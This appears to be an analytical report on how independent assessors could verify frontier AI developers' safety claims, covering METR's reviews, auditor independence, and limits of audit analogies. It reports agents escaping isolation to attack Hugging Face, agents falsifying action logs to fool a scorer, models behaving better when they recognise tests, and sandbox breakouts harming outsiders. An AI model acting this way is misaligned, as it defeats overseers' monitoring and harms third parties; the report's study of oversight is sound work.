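A review like METR's of Anthropic would do little to verify the hypothetical developer's first statement, that it assessed every model before release and escalated every alert. In those reviews, METR mainly read documents, asked questions and judged reasoning. It does not describe checks such as comparing 12 sign-offs with 12 release dates or tracing alerts from a monitor to a log. Without checks of this kind, a reviewer could correctly conclude that an argument relying on Anthropic's bioweapon filters was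 sound and never learn that the filters were off for 133 million chats.

METR's method is best suited to the second statement, that the developer's evidence supports its risk assessment. METR breaks the argument into claims and rates the information and reasoning behind each one. Its ratings are judgements, but it publishes its reasons, so other experts can dispute them. If the invented developer had based its assessment on a survey like Anthropic's, a sustainability assurer would probably have to give a qualified or adverse conclusion on this statement, even if the assurer thought the risk was low.

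METR agreed with Anthropic each time on something like the third statement, that the remaining risk is very low. This was an expert opinion, because there was still no criterion for "very low", and the opinion depended heavily on what the models couldn't yet do. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months as models improved. A developer with much more capable models would need strong evidence about the models' goals or about its own safeguards, and METR's reviews found that the evidence about goals was one of the weaker parts of Anthropic's case.

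## Who chooses, pays and can silence the assessor

METR's agreement with Anthropic that a risk is very low means more if METR could have disagreed without harming its own interests. Assessors in other industries seldom have that freedom, because the company they check usually hires them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

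### Random auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and files a report with the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm can check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

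Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to these plants to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

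Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile for pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

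Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The false reports therefore can't all have come from a few dishonest firms.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor on a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

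The repeat visits also needed something to measure. An engineer could return to the same outlet, typically ten days later, and compare the two readings. At the invented developer, a second team could similarly re-run the hacking tasks or recheck the 400 alert timestamps, but nobody could check the claim that "the remaining risk is very low" by repeating a measurement.

### Who finds more violations

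What an auditor reports depends on who is on the audit team as well as on who pays. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid for the audit than when the supplier did. They also reported more when nobody on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had more experience or training, and when it included at least one woman.

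The study wasn't an experiment, so unmeasured differences between factories may explain part of the pattern, and a longer list of violations isn't always more accurate. The result for returning auditors is still a concern for AI, where few organisations can do the work. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and grow closer to the managers. By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. It has surely learned a lot about Anthropic's weak points, but a team that had never read an Anthropic report might ask questions that METR no longer thinks of.

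### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 70% of developers are sound, meaning that an assessor who knew everything would pass them. Suppose also that real assessors pass 95% of sound developers and 90% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 665 of the 700 sound ones and 270 of the 300 unsound ones pass. Since 665 of the 935 developers with a clean report are sound, a clean report raises the probability that a developer is sound only from 70% to 71%.

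| Unsound developers that pass | Chance a developer is sound after a pass | Chance it is sound after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 10% | 96% | 11% |

The certificate can look the same in all three rows, so to tell which one applies, a reader needs to know how often this kind of assessor fails anyone and how doing so affects the assessor's business.

A fairly good assessor's certificate is also weaker evidence if the developer can change assessors and suppress bad reports. Suppose developers in the middle row can try up to three assessors in turn and publish only a pass. If the assessors judge independently, an unsound developer gets a pass 87.5% of the time, and a published pass raises confidence only to 73%. A pass is therefore more informative when the assessor has the right to publish a failure.

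### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the negotiations were difficult, and both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

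Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content. METR's terms were much worse for its earlier reviews, when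 it interviewed one employee and couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist.

SecureBio is using its first-tier access to review Anthropic's August findings on chemical and biological weapons. If that review never appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio failed to finish it or Anthropic disliked it. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review.

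The consulting firm Accenture raises more obvious doubts about independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic says long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

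On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with a frontier developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives Anthropic's own test, which includes holding no equity in the company being evaluated. A firm could pass that test and still want to stay on good terms with a business partner.

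METR passes most tests of financial independence. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also can't do this work without access from developers, and losing that access would hurt it more than losing a fee. It discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

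### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their terms differ, and the published ones are mostly tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
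| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about these limits. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves which of its staff can take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI can't keep a bad result from its own overseers. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. The OpenAI agents that broke into the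 AI company Hugging Face in July were internal, so a public report restricted to released models would leave out that kind of system.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Auditors don't rely on interviews alone either, but they don't usually let the company under audit decide what counts as confirmed. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer told an assessor about a model missing from the list of 12 releases, and no record survived. The developer could decline to confirm it. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could then say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

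METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, even if the work turns out to be useful.

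In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

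If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, however, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Anyone off the list who wants to report a problem therefore has to accept that their employer will know about the conversation, and by November OpenAI's staff had a reason to be nervous about that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation.

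Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three called the reasons pretexts in statements reported by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

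OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter, but doesn't say what the breach was.

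Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Wang's account fits OpenAI's statement that the matter wasn't only about evaluators, and companies have legitimate reasons to discipline people who mishandle secrets. But OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check its account. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

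The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on which account is true. They have seen METR's main contact lose a job, reportedly over how that contact worked, and they don't know exactly what wasn't allowed. Some of them will say less to the next assessor. A developer could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may tell an assessor, and by letting someone outside management decide whether an employee broke the rule.

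### Comparing the remedies

Paying assessors from a central fund, and having someone other than the developer choose them, is the option with the best evidence, which comes from the audit experiment in Gujarat. It removes the reward for leniency, but the developer still controls access. It could also do harm if the fund's managers picked assessors at random from a list of organisations that mostly lacked the expertise. There may be only a handful of competent assessors for frontier AI, so a regulator might do better to choose one than to pick at random.

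Rotation alone is probably a weak safeguard. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were filing the false reports. It presumably didn't stop them because each new auditor needed clients as much as the last one. Rotation may still keep assessors from becoming too familiar with a developer. Short and colleagues' finding was about individual auditors who returned to a supplier, so METR could get some of the benefit by sending different people each year while keeping what it has learned as an organisation.

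Accreditation screens auditors for competence but does little about bias unless the accrediting body also checks their work. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still reported false readings. California's new register of AI auditors will be more useful if someone reads a sample of their files. Illinois has its own rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and payment, but it will also have to decide whether to have someone check their work.

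The PCAOB, which inspects the work of financial auditors in the United States, concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, these are high failure rates for an old, licensed and closely regulated profession, and nobody knows the equivalent rate for AI assessors.

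Inspection suits AI better than Gujarat's repeat readings in one respect, because an inspector doesn't have to measure catastrophic risk, only read the assessor's file and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But Illinois lets developers restrict the notes and copies an auditor takes, so the file may be incomplete. Developers could be required to keep the auditor's full papers on their premises for inspectors to read later.

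An overseer could also test assessors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the invented developer's cooperation, an overseer could add two backdated sign-offs to a copy of the release files and give that copy to several assessors. An assessor who missed both would have to explain why. After many such tests, readers would start to learn which row of the table above an assessor belongs in, at least for faults of that kind.

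Legal liability tends to come late, and the penalties can be small. The accountants of the failed crypto exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, according to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Liability could work reasonably well when an assessor misses a backdated signature, but when an assessor approves a claim of very low risk, it would mostly matter after a catastrophe, when a fine would be irrelevant.

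### Licensed private verifiers

Scholl was responding to a popular proposal for AI. In the version from the non-profit Fathom, the government sets safety standards based on outcomes and licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part get partial protection from liability. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar scheme in which the private regulator could also impose real penalties on developers.

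Scholl objects that credit rating agencies worked much like this before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. The government certified the agencies, but a strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened the lenient agencies' survival. Scholl expects licensed AI verifiers to compete in the same way, by doing the minimum quickly and cheaply. Some customers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because others would bear most of the damage if something went wrong.

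Supporters rely mainly on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if the developers it certifies fail to meet the standards. That is a real threat where failures are frequent and visible, as when an AI product leaks customers' data. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where a careless verifier could go for years without a visible failure. Governments may also hesitate to close one of very few verifiers. Scholl says they have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for that reason.

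They also argue that verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety. Scholl replies that random assignment, part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, would destroy this incentive. But Gujarat's auditors competed on accuracy even though plants couldn't choose them, because the most accurate half earned 50% more than the least accurate quarter. A licensing body could do the same with AI verifiers by giving more work to those that find more planted errors. Verifiers would then compete for the licensing body's approval instead of the developer's, which is probably what supporters of licensing want. However, this would only reward skill at finding the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

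## Where the comparison with established assurance fails

Random assignment and planted errors can give an assessor an incentive to be accurate, but they can't replace missing evidence. How much of an AI developer's claim an assessor can honestly sign depends on how far the comparison with accounting holds.

### The case for the comparison

Company accounts also depend on judgement, which people often overlook when they argue that safety involves too much of it to audit. A bank with $10 billion in loans has to estimate how much its borrowers will fail to repay. If it expects to lose 2%, it sets aside $200 million, and the auditor has to judge that estimate long before most of the losses happen. When a company buys another for $500 million more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill. It then has to keep using forecasts of future earnings to check whether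 the goodwill is still worth that much. Auditors also consider whether a company can keep trading for about another year, and they can't confirm any of these judgements by writing to a bank, as they can with a cash balance.

Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the basic structure of an audit, in which an independent party judges a claim against criteria, works for any kind of claim. Brown's main example is the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission modelled its rules for these audits on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. The large accounting firms coped with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. But auditors struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for judging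 that.

Brown concludes that AI needs better criteria and technical methods, while the rules on independence, evidence and reporting can stay as they are. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the Commission's approach, so Brown has a stake in this conclusion. The example is still good evidence that accountants can assure procedures at a technology company, but much weaker evidence that they can assure what the technology does. Brown acknowledges that no settled guidance exists on how much to sample from a system whose output varies from run to run.

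### Results that never arrive

A bank eventually learns how accurate its estimates of loan defaults are. If it has 10,000 similar loans and expects 2% of them to default, it expects 200 defaults, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 30. If 350 default, something was wrong with the estimate. A recession might explain one bad year, because borrowers tend to fail together, but after several years the bank, its auditor and its regulator know a good deal about how accurate its estimates are.

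Catastrophes don't provide this kind of feedback. The formula for the sample of alerts, with years in place of alerts, gives the highest yearly risk *p* that *n* years without a catastrophe can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk the record can't rule out |
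|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 years without one. Ten developers could accumulate that record together in 300 years, but only if they all had the same risk and it never changed.

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem and deal with it by breaking an accident into steps. For example, a pump fails, then its backup fails, and then an operator misses the alarm. Each of these happens often enough to measure, and if each has a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. An AI developer could likewise estimate how often a model attempts something harmful, how often the monitor misses it, and how often staff respond too late. But multiplying these figures assumes that the steps are independent. If each figure is again 1 in 10, but a model that can fool the monitor can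 always fool the staff too, the risk is 1 in 100.

Near misses can also inform risk estimates. After several companies and testers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was right to raise the rating, but nobody can tell whether it did so by enough, because neither rating has a number attached.

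Developers can count common harms, such as leaks of customer data, so these harms differ from loan losses only in degree. For practical purposes, catastrophes differ in kind, because nobody will live to see the record of outcomes needed to test a safety claim about them.

### Models that recognise a test

Cash stays the same when an auditor counts it, but an AI model can behave differently when it is tested. Other products have done this too. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and cut emissions while it lasted. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for it in the code. But a language model that behaves differently under test probably learned to do so in training, so investigators may not find any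 code that causes it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by showing each one 746 records of AI conversations and tasks and asking which came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each company's family did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old.

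Those scores measure an ability. They don't show whether a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or acts differently when it suspects that it is. The most recent figures on this concern the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without better estimates, an assessor knows that the evidence is affected but can't correct for it.

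A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task they often cheat on, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

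Good results are harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may have improved, or it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. It and Fable 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% and showed less sign of acting on test awareness.

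Some evidence also suggests that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance differed by more than 1% between the two settings in only five of 25 models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to spotting a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

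The more often the model recognises the tests, the weaker a clean result is as evidence. Suppose the invented developer runs 100 tests on its July model, which misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. The developer has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one failure if the model recognises none of the tests, a 40% chance if it recognises 90, and a 5% chance if it recognises 99. In the last case, running another 100 tests of the same kind would add very little.

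Recognising a test can make a model's result worse or better. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A model may also score too well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

An embedded assessor has a further problem, because models also respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer mentions the user's identity, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. An assessor who works from a company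 account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer does.

Assessors have partial remedies. They can run the same test with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish the difference in results. They can also sample real conversations, although Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Developers can decline to rely on a bad test. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised them so clearly that the company didn't trust the results to be representative (quoted in Willison 2025). In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it will keep several separate lines of argument, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

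This makes tests of a model's behaviour different in kind from anything in a company's accounts, but it doesn't affect the timestamps on the 400 alerts.

### Changes within the year

Financial auditors deal with mid-year changes in a company's accounting software and managers by testing controls across the whole period and asking what changed. AI developers change faster. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release, when a way around its safeguards came to light. An opinion signed on release day would have described a product that was unavailable three days later.

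It can also be hard to say what an assessor has tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's coding tool passed flagged requests to an older model and recorded the switch in a separate log. Outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, before the 5.2 release, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is a cautious way to judge what the model can do, but it reveals less about how the released version behaves.

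Some problems appear only in use. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged during monitored internal use, after the first round of tests.

Anthropic handles frequent releases by explaining what has changed since its last risk argument. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that it lets old arguments stay in use for too long, because the company can dismiss each change as small. Suppose each of the invented developer's 12 releases in a year raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, and the assessor treats any increase under 25% as immaterial. Every release passes, yet the risk more than triples by the end of the year. The assessor should therefore compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the previous release.

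Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. This costs more than an annual audit but uses a familiar method, so it differs from established assurance only in degree.

### Records that models write

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared service that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company with no part in the experiment. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

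An assessor who checked the isolation on paper would probably have passed it, because each agent had its own sandbox, as intended. The weakness was in the package service that all the agents needed, which, as METR understands it, nobody had designed to keep its users apart. A test of whether staff had set up the sandboxes correctly would also have missed it. The service's raw records held more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. An assessor who searched for messages between agents in June might have found some. A direct test would be to leave a message in one sandbox and try to read it from another, but the tester would still need to think of trying the package service.

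The agents also interfered with the evidence. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify that record, and some made it show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). Every case it found was a small, obvious trial, but METR notes that more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

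METR had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Its AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and often accepted the attackers' view of events. METR caught none of them lying but couldn't rule it out. METR also says it could not have completed the investigation in the time available without them.

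A person can be misled in the same way. When peralice first looked at Fable 5.2's work, the model's explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed wrong to call it cheating. The code turned out to use different numbers from the ones the model had described.

One of accountants' main defences against dishonest bookkeepers is to separate duties, so that whoever handles the cash doesn't also keep the books. An AI developer can do the same by storing logs where its agents can't write to them and by using another company's model to grade the tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems independently, together they will miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing.

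Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI summaries to give auditors the gist of material too sensitive to share. If the developer's own model writes the summary, auditors should be able to check a random sample of it against the originals.

AI-written records differ from a human bookkeeper's in degree. Auditors already know how to treat a record whose author has a reason to falsify it, but they have rarely had to check this much material, or to use AI assistants so closely related to the models that wrote the records.

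### Harm to people outside the company

A company that finds a mistake in its accounts can publish corrected figures, and a court can order it to compensate investors. But correcting a risk report does not help people whom a model has already harmed.

The people harmed by an AI system may have no connection with its developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, so the harm came from the safety testing itself. Those affected weren't customers or investors, and no assessor's report would have been addressed to them.

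Banking crises also cost bystanders their jobs, and aircraft and dams can kill people who never chose to rely on them. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it should change how much evidence an assessor asks for. Suppose delaying a release would cost $50 million. If the release could do $1 billion of damage, delay is worthwhile on average when the chance of that damage is above 5%, so the assessor would need to be about 95% sure that the release is harmless. If it could do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the assessor would need to be about 99.95% sure.

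### A draft opinion

These differences affect the invented developer's three statements unequally. The first is about what staff did, and the assessor can check it against records that no model could edit. The second relies partly on tests that the models may have recognised, and the third on results that nobody will see. An honest opinion should therefore answer each one separately. Using the invented findings so far, it might read:

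> **Part 1** gives reasonable assurance about what staff did. In our opinion, in all material respects, staff ran the required tests and the safety lead signed an assessment before each of the 12 releases from January to December. Staff escalated 366 of the 400 logged alerts within 24 hours. The developer first stated that it had escalated every alert, and corrected this at our request. We searched server records for other releases and the monitor's raw output for unlogged alerts, and found none. Three sign-offs contained no comments, and the safety lead gave one of them four minutes after receiving a 90-page report. **Part 2** gives our judgement, without assurance, on whether the evidence supports the risk assessment. For the July model, we judge that it does not. The developer reported that the model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, below the danger threshold of 50, but the model succeeded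 in 550 of our 1,000 attempts. For the other 11 releases, we found the reasoning sound, but the models may have recognised some tests, and we could not measure how much this improved their results. Other experts could reasonably disagree with us. **Part 3** gives no assurance and no conclusion on whether the remaining risk is very low, because the developer has not defined "very low" and neither its records nor our tests could establish it. Parts 1 and 2 do not support a claim that the risk is very low. Part 1 covers last year only. Part 2 expires on 30 June, or earlier if the developer releases or widely uses a more capable model, weakens a safeguard, changes a danger threshold or has a serious incident.

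The second part resembles one of METR's reviews, and its value depends on the assessor's expertise and published reasons. It isn't limited assurance, because the IAASB doesn't allow limited assurance as a fallback when the criteria are unsuitable. Putting it beside a formal opinion may make it seem more authoritative than it is. Separate documents would avoid that, but the developer could then advertise the formal opinion without mentioning the review.

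Refusing to give assurance on the third statement doesn't imply that the risk is high. An assessor with the right expertise could still offer a personal estimate, as METR has done, so long as nobody presents it as an audit finding.

Someone has to enforce the expiry clause. The developer will usually be the first to know that it has weakened a safeguard, so the contract should require it to tell the assessor within a few days. The assessor could then mark the opinion as expired on its own website, where customers can check.

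### Will readers take it as a safety certificate?

Many readers will probably think a verifier's statement guarantees more than it does. Accountants have long complained of an "expectation gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees far more than it does, such as the absence of fraud. Readers of sustainability reports seem to notice who signed at least as much as what the signature covers. Even a carefully worded refusal in part 3 may be of little help to a customer who sees only "independently audited" on the developer's home page.

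Publishing no opinion wouldn't solve this, because the developer's claim of very low risk would remain on its website unchallenged, and customers would never learn that the July model exceeded the danger threshold. The objection is strong against a badge or a one-word pass, which can't include the refusal, but weaker against a three-part document. The assessor could test the objection before publication by showing the draft to 200 customers and asking them whether the assessor had found the models safe. If 60 say yes, the assessor could move part 3 to the top and test the new draft on another 200.

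The contract should also forbid the developer from quoting part 1 without part 3. Most people will read only the high-level summary that developers in Illinois must publish, so the assessor should insist on approving its wording.
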